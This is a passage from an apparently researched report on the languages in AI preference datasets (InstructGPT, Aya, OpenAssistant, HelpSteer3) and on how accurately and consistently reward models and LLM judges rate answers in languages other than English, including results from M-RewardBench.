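The count of 96 languages probably overstates how varied the conversations are. Zheng and colleagues give the number of languages in the release but not their shares. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from the same website, 78% of turns were in English. If that also held for the 33,000 conversations, the other 95 languages would share about 7,300, an average of 76 each. Most would have far fewer, since Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish would make up much of the non-English total. Some of the 96 may be errors by the language detector.

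Votes also can't make up for weak answers. Zheng and colleagues used visitors' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models, then tuned one version of Llama 2 on them and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The version based on votes did worse, and they blame the quality of the open models' answers. This problem was probably worse in languages that the open models of 2023 handled badly.

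The pools compare as follows:

| Dataset | Raters | Where the raters were | Non-English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | 4% or less |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | at least 143 | Mostly the US | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Birthplaces in 75 countries | 1% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | about 20% |
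| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 66% |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 13,383 | Anywhere with access to the site | 96 languages, shares not given |

If we measure user traffic by WildChat, where 47% of turns are in languages other than English, the coverage ratio for all non-English text together is about 0.02 for PRISM, 0.4 for HelpSteer3-Preference and 1.4 for Community Alignment. Community Alignment therefore overrepresents non-English text by this measure, but it includes only four languages besides English. It omits Spanish and Arabic, two of the three most common languages on ChatGPT after English, so their coverage ratio is 0. HelpSteer3-Preference includes Spanish, at about 2% of all samples, but not Arabic.

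### When a model does the rating

In many preference datasets, an LLM judge chose between the answers, so there is no group of human raters to describe. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from late 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge. UltraFeedback's "rater pool" is in effect one model and the instructions that the researchers gave it. The useful questions are which languages the judge handles well and whose preferences shaped it during training. Other datasets, including Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, combine older datasets, some with human labels and some with labels from models.

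GPT-4's own training included human feedback, so some human raters still had an indirect influence, but there is no record of who they were. GPT-4 also has biases that human raters do not. Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. A single judge can also make the same mistake throughout a dataset, while 40 contractors will at least make different ones.

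The best-known preference datasets did not use LLM judges to add languages, though this could have been a cheap way to do it. A researcher who has GPT-4 compare answers in Swahili doesn't need to hire Swahili speakers, although GPT-4's judgments may not be accurate in that language. UltraFeedback, Nectar, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference contain only English samples. Of the nine general-purpose preference datasets that Wang and colleagues compare, released between April 2022 and March 2025, seven are English-only. The other two, HelpSteer3-Preference and the volunteer-built OpenAssistant, used human raters.

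### Why the pools stay English

The English-only datasets with LLM judges are good evidence that difficulty in hiring is not the whole explanation, since they needed no human raters. Their prompts came from existing collections, such as ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, that were already mostly English. Developers also test reward models mainly in English, as Gureja and colleagues noted, so a team that added Vietnamese comparisons might see no benefit in its published scores.

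When people do the rating, quality control is probably the biggest obstacle. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly by comparing their rankings with the researchers' own, looking for agreement of around 75%. To run the same test in Hausa, it would have needed researchers who could judge Hausa answers. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues used a simpler check. They read samples of workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers who wrote well and had more interesting discussions. This favours people who write fluent English, even if others are just as good at judging which answers are helpful. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats this kind of selection as normal practice and describes suitable raters as educated people with "excellent proficiency in English".

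Anthropic also tried recruiting from "the general and international MTurk worker population", but Bai and colleagues report in a footnote that the data quality was considerably lower. This is weak evidence against foreign raters, because Bai and colleagues relied on spot-checks and say they did no systematic study. The American workers they kept also had Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which the general population of workers lacks, so location may not explain the difference. Hiring in the United States did not guarantee agreement either. Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor next to results such as InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's contractors, many of them in Asia, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The two figures measure different things on different tasks, but they give no reason to think that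 good raters are mainly American.

Recruitment platforms further limit who can rate answers. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the UK and the United States, and that its workers elsewhere are concentrated in Europe and North America. NVIDIA had to use a second company for its multilingual raters.

Cost also rises with every language a developer adds. The general part of HelpSteer3-Preference has 18,638 samples. To collect that many in each of its 13 other languages, with at least three raters per sample, NVIDIA would have needed about 727,000 judgments, roughly six times the minimum for the entire dataset. Ouyang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task. If cross-lingual transfer works well enough, a developer has little reason to pay for comparisons in other languages.

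It is hard to tell from outside how far the leading companies have moved away from English since then. The papers from NVIDIA and Meta are unusually detailed, and Wang and colleagues report that 2.1% of the multilingual raters were in Benin. But these papers describe datasets that anyone can download, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots also have private ones. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. The roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms are about twice as many as all the pools in the table combined, but the figure isn't broken down by language. The private data could be much more multilingual than any public dataset, or as heavily English as InstructGPT's.

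## Volunteer-built multilingual datasets compared with user traffic

Volunteers cost little and can live in countries where recruitment platforms have few workers, so they can avoid some of the obstacles that keep paid rater pools English-speaking. In 2023, two large projects collected chatbot training data from volunteers. Aya, run by Cohere For AI, the non-profit research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, aimed at languages other than English from the start. OpenAssistant, a project by open-source developers, became multilingual without making that an explicit goal. Only OpenAssistant published rankings of answers, and neither project's mix of languages is much like that of chatbot users.

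### How volunteers built the Aya Dataset

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where people could write training examples in any language they knew well, on a phone or a computer. The site collected data from June to December 2023. At first, volunteers could log in only through the chat service Discord, which few people use in some countries. Registrations jumped in several new countries after the organisers added Google accounts, so the login options affected which languages got data.

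Volunteers could do three kinds of work. One was original annotation, in which they wrote a prompt and an answer from scratch, without help from a language model. For example, one Malay prompt is a question about what nasi lemak is, and the answer describes the dish, where people eat it and how coconut milk makes the rice rich.

In re-annotation, volunteers improved existing pairs. The team translated 19 public datasets with Meta's NLLB model and loaded about a million translated pairs into the site. Volunteers could also edit examples from older collections or pairs that other volunteers had written.

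In the last task, peer review, a volunteer compared an edited pair with the earlier version and rated the edit from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). If the rating was below 5, the volunteer could make further changes.

Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a score to reward quality as well as quantity:

score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of pairs a volunteer edited, Q is the average rating of those edits, C is the number of original pairs, and T₊ / T is the share of votes on the originals that were thumbs-up. A volunteer with 200 edits rated 4.2 on average and 100 original pairs with 80% thumbs-up votes would score 1.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 320. Edits with an average rating of 3, which meant no noticeable difference, added nothing to the score. The guidelines also urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers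 became markedly longer after the score appeared. A model trained on these answers will probably learn to write longer answers too.

Six regional leads coordinated the work, two each for Europe and Latin America and one each for Africa and Asia. They recruited 84 native speakers as language ambassadors, who found volunteers, suggested sources and looked out for problems specific to their language. Some ambassadors held weekly sessions where people wrote examples together. Volunteers who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions earned certificates and Aya clothing.

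The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of which Singh and colleagues class as low-resource. They left out languages with fewer than 50 contributions. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch, and the other 65,270 are edits. Two-thirds of the edits revise original pairs that are also in the dataset, so it has closer to 160,000 separate examples.

### How many people wrote it, and in which languages

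Singh and colleagues give two figures for the number of contributors. The larger, 2,997 people in 119 countries, includes everyone who registered on the site. Cohere's *Aya at a glance* seems to round it up to "over 3,000 independent researchers". The smaller, 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, comes from the fact sheet at the end of their paper. Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but probably about a third of the people who registered never contributed anything.

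The number who wrote the published pairs is probably lower still. The download page for Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset* gives demographic details for only 1,456 annotators. Languages had an average of 24.75 annotators each, which comes to about 1,600 across 65 languages, and that total counts twice anyone who wrote in two languages. The remaining contributors may have only reviewed other people's work, or written in languages that were left out of the published dataset.

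Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has the most pairs (14,597, or about 7% of the dataset) and Kurdish has the fewest (79), though both languages have tens of millions of speakers. English makes up only 2%. By region, 58.8% of contributions came from Asia, 27.4% from Africa, and the remaining 13.8% from Europe, Latin America and everywhere else.

Half of the languages in Aya had 15 annotators or fewer. Twelve had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one each. No second Zulu speaker edited the Zulu examples, so a model trained on them learns one volunteer's interests and style.

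One volunteer's mistakes can matter a lot at this scale. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, more than the average language's total of about 3,100. This person had misunderstood the format and entered a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction to the chatbot.

Some gaps were due to conflict rather than a lack of interest in the project. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, but contributions stopped suddenly as civil war spread in Myanmar. The project's ambassador for Armenian also had to withdraw because of a conflict, and the final dataset has no Armenian.

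### The Aya Collection is mostly machine-made

The Aya Collection has 513 million pairs in 114 languages and is about 2,500 times as large as the Aya Dataset. Volunteers wrote very little of it, though people often cite its size as Aya's. It combines 44 existing datasets the team converted with templates and 19 the team translated by machine.

A template is a fixed instruction with a gap, such as a request to write an article for a given headline. A program fills the gap with a headline from a news dataset and uses the real article as the answer, so one template can produce thousands of pairs of instructions and answers. Fluent speakers wrote templates in their own languages, which Singh and colleagues believe no project had done on a large scale before.

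The translated part has more obvious problems. An English test prompt asked which is a species of fish, "Bleak or Weary". A bleak is a fish, but NLLB translated the word as an adjective, so the Spanish version offered a choice between "discouraged" and "tired". When professional editors reviewed 200 translated test prompts in each of six languages, they changed 41% of the Arabic prompts and 86.5% of the Russian ones. Many of the corrections were small. In French, the editors changed 84.5% of the prompts but only about 6% of the words.

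Volunteers also gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to examples from different sources. They approved 81% of Aya's original pairs and about 50% of those from xP3, an earlier collection built from templates. They may have been generous to the Aya pairs, which came from their own community. Still, a Collection pair is probably worth much less than a hand-written one.

### Example answers without comparisons

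Each Aya entry has one prompt and one answer. Developers can use the dataset for supervised fine-tuning, but training a reward model requires both a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt, so Aya alone doesn't fill the gap in multilingual preference data.

The website collected something close to comparisons. Every edit is a second version that somebody presumably thought was better, and reviewers rated many of the edits against the originals. But the files Cohere For AI released contain only the prompt, the answer, the language, the type of annotation and an annotator ID. They don't include the ratings or link edits to the pairs they revise.

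A researcher could try to match the 43,641 revised originals to their earlier versions by looking for similar text, then treat the revision as the preferred answer. A reward model trained on these pairs might mainly learn to favour longer answers, because editing lengthened them by 40% on average. Volunteers may also have changed the prompt in many cases, so the two answers would no longer respond to the same prompt.

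### OpenAssistant's ranked replies

OpenAssistant collected preference data. The German non-profit LAION launched the project in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

One volunteer wrote a prompt, several others replied as if they were the chatbot, and someone could continue from any of the replies, so each conversation branched. Other volunteers ranked the replies to the same message. Their rankings often conflicted, so the project merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time and gives priority to the clearest majorities.

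InstructGPT's raters ranked answers from the model itself, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that people had written. A reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings learns to distinguish careful human replies from careless ones, but during preference tuning it scores chatbot text, which tends to have different flaws.

Preference tuning had mixed results. OpenAssistant's preference-tuned version of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model got a higher chat rating than the version with SFT alone (1068 against 979 on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess). But it solved 15% of the problems in a coding test, while the SFT-only version solved 20%. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that ranking human replies is part of the reason preference tuning helped less than it had for InstructGPT.

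Most of the 66,497 conversation trees contain no preference data, because 52,159 of them consist of a single prompt that nobody answered. Only 10,968 are complete. A small number of people wrote a large share of the messages. Among the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26.

OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1* lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish. No other language reaches 10,000. Catalan (2,260) and Basque (947) have more messages than Arabic (666), and Hindi is missing.

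### Measuring the distance from user traffic

Zhao and colleagues included OpenAssistant in the table that compares WildChat's languages with those of other datasets. This makes it possible to calculate a coverage ratio for each language:

| Language | OpenAssistant | WildChat | Difference in points | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.02% | 52.94% | +3.08 | 1.06 |
| Chinese | 4.08% | 13.38% | −9.30 | 0.30 |
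| Russian | 10.25% | 11.61% | −1.36 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 17.56% | 2.66% | +14.90 | 6.60 |
| French | 3.28% | 3.42% | −0.14 | 0.96 |
| German | 3.87% | 1.30% | +2.57 | 2.98 |
| Other | 4.94% | 14.69% | −9.75 | 0.34 |

English, French and Russian have close to their proportional shares. Chinese has less than a third of its share, and Spanish has more than six times its share. The Spanish ratio is so high partly because WildChat contains little Spanish. If Spanish made up 8% of real traffic, for example, the ratio would be 2.2.

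Total variation distance turns all these differences into a single number:

distance = ½ × Σ |dᵢ − tᵢ|

Here dᵢ is language i's share of the dataset and tᵢ is its share of user traffic. The sum is halved because it counts each mismatch twice, once as an excess in one language and once as a shortfall in another. The result is the percentage of the dataset that would have to change language to match the traffic. For OpenAssistant, the differences add up to 41.1 points, so the distance is about 21. An English-only dataset is 47 points from WildChat, so by this measure OpenAssistant's volunteers closed more than half of the gap.

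The distance of 21 is a lower bound because the "other" row combines many languages. If the two datasets shared no languages in that row, the distance would be about 25. Using the message counts from OpenAssistant's dataset card instead of turns raises the distance to 26 and the Spanish ratio to 10.

The choice of traffic log matters more. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log from the Chatbot Arena website, is 25 points from WildChat. An English-only dataset is 22 points from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant is 28, which reverses their ranking against WildChat. OpenAssistant has much more Spanish and Russian than LMSYS-Chat-1M, and much less English.

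English makes up 2% of the Aya Dataset and 53% of WildChat, so the distance between them is at least 51 points, which puts Aya further from WildChat than an English-only dataset would be. Aya is still more useful for training a multilingual chatbot, because English examples are easy to find elsewhere. If a developer mixed Aya with an equal number of English pairs, the English share would be 51%, close to WildChat's, but the shares of the other languages would still depend on volunteers' choices.

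Those choices depended heavily on who was organising and promoting the work. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known people in Spanish-language machine learning, and they thank Carlos Santana, who makes popular AI videos in Spanish. Aya's organisers had not planned to include Wolof, a West African language, but added it because volunteers contributed so much. The Malagasy ambassador was planning hackathons to build voice-to-text apps for people who can't read. Such enthusiasm has no particular connection with how many people use chatbots in a language.

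Volunteers' choices also affect the content. Aya's Telugu ambassador told a Toronto newspaper that the volunteers had included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find. These poems may fill a gap, as chatbots knew little about the form, but they are little evidence of what Telugu speakers usually ask.

OpenAssistant's prompts also differ from ordinary use. They average 33 tokens, about a ninth of the WildChat average. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.5% of user turns in OpenAssistant as toxic, compared with 6% in WildChat. Volunteers following guidelines that ask for politeness rarely write requests that a deployed chatbot needs to refuse, so a dataset could match users' mix of languages and still lack such requests.

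### Whether traffic is the right target

The argument for matching a dataset's languages to user traffic is that a developer with a fixed budget helps the most conversations by improving the languages people already use. NVIDIA did roughly this when it based the mix of languages in HelpSteer3-Preference on ShareGPT's prompts. By this reasoning, collecting 14,597 Malagasy pairs was a poor use of effort if hardly anyone talks to chatbots in Malagasy, and having only 666 Arabic messages in OpenAssistant is a more serious failure than having only 79 Kurdish pairs in Aya.

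User traffic can understate demand for a language because people avoid languages in which a chatbot works badly, as Daepp and Slaughter's Copilot data suggested. Suppose 20 out of every 100 users would rather write in Swahili, but 15 of them switch to English because the Swahili answers are poor. The log shows 5% Swahili. A dataset with 5% Swahili has a coverage ratio of 1 against traffic, but only 0.25 against the share of users who prefer Swahili. If the answers stay poor, the next log will look the same and seem to confirm that demand is low. Singh and colleagues make a broader version of this argument when they write that datasets "make the poor poorer and the rich richer".

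Some of those 15 people might keep using English even if the Swahili answers were excellent, because they study or work in English. A company could find out how many by improving its chatbot in one language and checking whether use of that language grew more than use of similar languages it had not improved.

Volunteer effort is also an imperfect measure of demand. Singh and colleagues suggest that people may contribute less if they believe current technology serves their language badly, which would give volunteer datasets the same bias as traffic. They didn't test this, and they list other possible reasons, such as how much time people can spare and how they feel about sharing data. Malagasy speakers contributed the most despite having little existing technology, so poor technology may motivate some communities even if it discourages others.

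Proportional shares also don't account for how much data each language needs. A dataset of Aya's size that matched WildChat's language shares would have about 108,000 English pairs and about 200 for a language with 0.1% of the traffic. Moving 2,000 pairs from English to that language would remove less than 2% of the English examples and give the smaller language about eleven times as many as before. This is a good argument for guaranteeing every language a minimum and dividing the rest by traffic. The right minimum depends on cross-lingual transfer, and 200 pairs may be plenty if behaviour learned in English carries over well.

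Cohere's later Aya models covered fewer languages than the Collection. The *Aya 23 technical report* describes two models, with 8 billion and 35 billion parameters, that anyone can download. Cohere built them from its Command model and the Aya Collection to support 23 languages. The report warns that performance can drop sharply in languages missing from pretraining, a problem that volunteers' example answers may not fix. Malagasy is not one of the 23, although it has more pairs in the Aya Dataset than any other language.

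Cohere also added preference tuning to later Aya models and gave Aya Vision the ability to interpret images. According to the newsletter article *Equally Fluent in Many Languages*, the 32-billion-parameter version of Aya Vision won 50% to 64% of comparisons on AyaVisionBench against models more than twice its size.

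## How accurately reward models judge answers in other languages

When a reward model ranks two Hindi answers in the wrong order, preference tuning pushes the chatbot towards the worse one, and a developer who tests only in English won't notice. In 2024, Gureja and colleagues released M-RewardBench to measure how often this happens. Every reward model they tried was less accurate in other languages than in English. Newer models have closed most of that gap, but M-RewardBench consists almost entirely of text translated from English. Automated judges' ratings still differ considerably from those of native speakers when the answers were written in the speakers' own language.

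### How M-RewardBench works

Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the prompts and answers in RewardBench, an English benchmark with 2,985 items. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and people have checked which answer is better. Human reviewers then looked for bad translations and for items that make little sense outside English. For example, they removed a request for two words that rhyme with "moon" and a request to improve the grammar of an English sentence. They also removed coding questions that translation software handles badly, such as ones about Excel functions.

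This left 2,869 items: 296 from ordinary chat, 407 from harder chat, 736 on safety and 1,430 on reasoning. Each item appears in 23 languages (22 if simplified and traditional Chinese count as one), so researchers can compare a model's choices on the same content across languages. Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the model picks the answer that the English label marks as better, and guessing would give 50%.

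The study covers three types of reward model. A classifier is a separate model, like InstructGPT's, that scores each answer and picks the one with the higher score. An implicit reward model is a chatbot trained with DPO, and it picks the answer whose probability that training raised by the larger factor. A generative reward model is an LLM judge that receives the prompt, both answers and a note on which languages to expect, then writes a short explanation and ends with its choice, "A" or "B".

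### How the models of 2024 did

The generative models scored 3% lower on average than they did in English, and 6% lower at worst. The classifiers and the implicit models scored over 8% lower on average, and over 13% lower at worst. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 83.5%, and its scores ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The best classifier, URM Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 76.2%, but scored 79.8% in Spanish and only 64.0% in Hebrew.

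Gureja and colleagues also tested plain Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the family that URM builds on, as a generative judge. URM beat it by 14 points in Spanish and by roughly 9 to 16 points in every other language except Hebrew, where plain Llama scored 64.1%. The comparison is rough because the two models give their verdicts in different ways, but it suggests that training as a reward model can improve a model's judgment in 21 languages without improving it in Hebrew.

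Model size also complicates the comparison between the three types, because many of the generative models were far larger than the classifiers. But size can't explain all of the difference. The small Llama 3 8B, used as a generative judge, also had similar accuracy across languages, though it was not very good in any of them, scoring between 59% and 64%.

Losses also depended on the subject. The figures below are percentage points lost between English and the other languages, averaged over the ten best models, with two of those models for comparison:

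| Category | Ten best models | GPT-4 Turbo | URM Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.22 | 1.55 | 20.80 |
| Safety | 5.96 | 3.22 | 3.39 |
| Chat-Hard | 5.60 | 3.55 | 8.02 |
| Reasoning | 2.26 | 0.84 gained | 6.64 |

In chat, the seven generative models in the top ten lost less than 2 points on average, while the other three lost about 17, so the average for chat describes hardly any actual model. Reasoning held up best, probably because it includes mathematics and programming, and code looks the same whatever language surrounds it. In safety, changes ranged from a loss of nearly 12 points for one classifier to a gain of 2.9 for Llama 3 70B. Mistakes in judging safety can train a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, or the reverse.

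### The same model, a different verdict

Two accuracy scores can match even though the model made its mistakes on different items. Gureja and colleagues therefore also compared each model's verdicts in English with its own verdicts on the same items in other languages, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the model picks the same answer in both languages, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means the verdict never changes between languages, and 0 means the two sets of verdicts agree no more often than they would by chance.

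Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on the same 100 items in both English and Indonesian. If it gets the same 20 items wrong in both languages, observed agreement (p_o) and kappa are both 1. If it gets a different 20 wrong in each language, its verdicts differ on 40 items, so p_o is 0.6 and, with chance agreement (p_e) of 0.5, kappa is only 0.2.

No model in the study reached a kappa of 1, which would mean perfect agreement between languages, and the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B, but its verdicts changed more between languages. Most of the changes came on chat items, where there is often no objectively right answer, rather than on safety or reasoning items.

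Later judges were also inconsistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two sets of verdicts at once. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge they tested, but its kappa was only 0.54 on its best yes-or-no task and 0.32 on its best grading task. They also tested Aya Expanse, which Cohere had tuned on multilingual data, and found no sign that such tuning makes a model a better multilingual judge.

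Consistent judgments can also be wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge's consistency, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 over six datasets. It was highest on a knowledge test where the judge was 56% accurate, and only 0.24 on a story-completion test where the judge was 74% accurate.

### Translation quality and language resources

Some of the apparent errors may come from the translation software. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google's translations with ones from NLLB, the Meta model that Aya's organisers also used, scores fell by 1 to 3 points, with the highest dropping from 83.5% to 81.2%. That is close to the 3% that generative models lost against English. Google's translations contain errors too, so perfect translations might shrink the gap further, but the researchers didn't try human translations.

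They also conclude that reward models do better in languages with more data, and the published scores broadly fit this. Averaged across all the models, accuracy is about 70% in Portuguese, Spanish and French and about 64% in Persian and Hebrew. But the study classifies Persian and Hindi as high-resource and Romanian as mid-resource, and accuracy is about 4 points higher in Romanian than in the other two. Romanian uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to Spanish and French. With so few languages, the effects of data, alphabet and language family are hard to separate.

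The benchmark also has little to say about truly low-resource languages, because it includes almost none. Swahili, Yoruba, Tagalog and Bengali are all missing.

### What a translated label cannot show

A reward model that changes its verdict between languages has made a mistake only if the correct verdict is the same in both. M-RewardBench assumes that it is, since every translated item keeps its English label.

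Gureja and colleagues checked a sample of labels by asking native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the answers. At first the speakers agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of the items. Most of the disagreements were on safety items where the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, and the researchers treated these as annotation errors. After they talked to the annotators and updated the labels to match what those items were supposed to test, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

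This is good evidence that translation rarely spoiled an item, but much weaker evidence that Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish speakers want the same answers as the original raters. A real difference in how cautious people want a chatbot to be would have looked like an annotation error. For example, one Indonesian item is about using valerian root or kava for anxiety. One answer declines to explain how to prepare a home-made remedy, and the other offers general guidance. Indonesia has a strong tradition of herbal medicine, so preferring the second answer is not obviously a mistake.

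Suppose most Indonesian speakers prefer the answer marked wrong on 5% of the items. A judge that matched their preferences perfectly would score 95%, while one that applied the English preferences to every item would score 100%. M-RewardBench can therefore detect an inconsistent judge, but it can't detect preferences that differ between communities, and it slightly penalises a judge that has learned them. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to test cultural preferences.

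Both translated answers started out as English text, so neither contains the mistakes a chatbot makes when it writes directly in Indonesian, such as using the wrong level of formality or slipping into another language. Only one part of the benchmark has labels that people made for multilingual text. It consists of 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese, which human translators had already scored. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better translation in 97% of the easy English-to-Chinese pairs but only 62.5% of the hard German-to-English ones.

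Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *M-Prometheus* that the choice of benchmark affects which judge looks best. They trained open judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters on data in English and five other languages. They tested these and other judges on M-RewardBench and on MM-Eval, which covers up to 18 languages and includes language-specific tasks, such as finding homophones or spotting an answer that mixes languages. GPT-4o beat the largest M-Prometheus model on M-RewardBench (85.8% to 79.5%) but lost to it on MM-Eval (71.9% to 77.3%).

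Pombal and colleagues describe MM-Eval as mostly native-speaker data, but *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a later study of multilingual judges, classes MM-Eval's prompts as translated. The reversal may be due more to the language-specific tasks, at which M-Prometheus is particularly good, than to where the text came from.

In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, they trained the same model twice with added data in French, Portuguese and Chinese. For one version they translated the data from English, and for the other Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it directly in those languages. The judge trained on translations did better on M-RewardBench (78.2% against 76.9%) and worse on everything else, including MM-Eval (62.8% against 64.8%) and the evaluation of literary translations. The differences are small, but are what one would expect if a translated benchmark such as M-RewardBench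 favours judges trained on translated text.

Some researchers now treat this as a bias to remove. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) presents a judge meant to be less affected by translationese, the slightly unnatural wording typical of translations. But translation is still the usual way to make a new benchmark. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), researchers built a test for judges of images and text by translating English items into 25 languages.

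### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so it doesn't show whether a model scores one language more generously than another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested for this by giving eight judges and reward models the same content in English and the languages of M-RewardBench. Answers in less familiar languages got higher scores. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom. For the prompted judges, the gap was about half a point on a five-point scale. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

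Score shifts between languages matter when a developer uses one cut-off for all of them, for example in a content filter. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of all answers passed, and found that pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model ranked safety answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", it ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

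The scores tended to be higher where the models were less certain about the text, but uncertainty did not explain the whole difference between languages. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with pass rates that differed between languages by up to 20 and 33 points, respectively. Adjusting the scores separately for each language removed about 61% of the gap on average.

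Reward models differ in how much they have this problem. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score answers in English and six other western European languages. One chatbot's average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a typical spread of about 6 points within a language. However, this is a less demanding test, because the languages are all fairly high-resource and the answers were not translations of one another.

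### How much of the gap newer judges have closed

Judges have improved quickly on M-RewardBench. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained a family of judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, which they believed was the widest coverage of any reward model at the time. They started with more than 3 million examples and had the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge each one and explain its reasoning. They kept an example only if the model reached the right verdict both when the instructions and reasoning were in English and when they were in the example's language. They also removed examples that a smaller model solved every time.

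Their results include English scores, and scores on an Indonesian preference benchmark called IndoPref:

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| R3 14B (trained on English only) | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |
| mR3 14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |

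The gap between English and the other languages is 1.6 points for mR3 and 2.9 for R3, a similar judge without the multilingual training. Most of the progress since 2024 seems to come from better general-purpose models rather than multilingual judge training. Before Anugraha and colleagues trained it to make mR3, Qwen3-14B already scored 88.5% on M-RewardBench, 5 points more than GPT-4 Turbo.

Classifiers have caught up too. Zhang and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2, a classifier whose preference training was entirely in English, averages 88.2%, though this doesn't establish whether it is good enough to train a multilingual chatbot. It still scores about 3 points lower on other languages than on the six European languages for which they give separate scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a generative judge that averages 90.8%, has almost no such gap.

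Results on IndoPref give reason not to read too much into these numbers. The best score on it is 74.1%, and M-Prometheus 14B does no better than chance, despite getting almost 80% on M-RewardBench. IndoPref has no English counterpart, so the lower scores may be due to harder items or noisier labels.

Anugraha and colleagues also found that judging was most accurate when both the instructions and the reasoning were in English, even if the answers were not. But their training made reasoning in other languages much more usable. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual correctness of the trained model's explanations in those languages at 2.78 out of 3, compared with 2.06 for the untrained model's.

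### Judges compared with native speakers

Meta's MENLO avoids several problems of translated labels. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote prompt templates in English with gaps for local details. One example is a question about how to ask politely for a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in the gaps. Language models then answered in the local language, so the answers contain flaws that models actually produce. At least three local annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, fit with local ways of speaking, or accuracy about local facts.

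The MENLO dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of Spanish and English. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.84. Detailed scoring guidelines probably helped. But one team wrote the prompt templates in English, so MENLO doesn't show what people in each place would have chosen to ask.

Judges without special training did poorly. When they saw both answers together, their ratings agreed with the human ratings on which answer was better, or whether the two tied, in 50% to 59.2% of the pairs, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. When they rated each answer separately, none got above 46%, even with a few rated examples to imitate. These percentages can't be compared with those from M-RewardBench, because it has no ties. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may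 do better.

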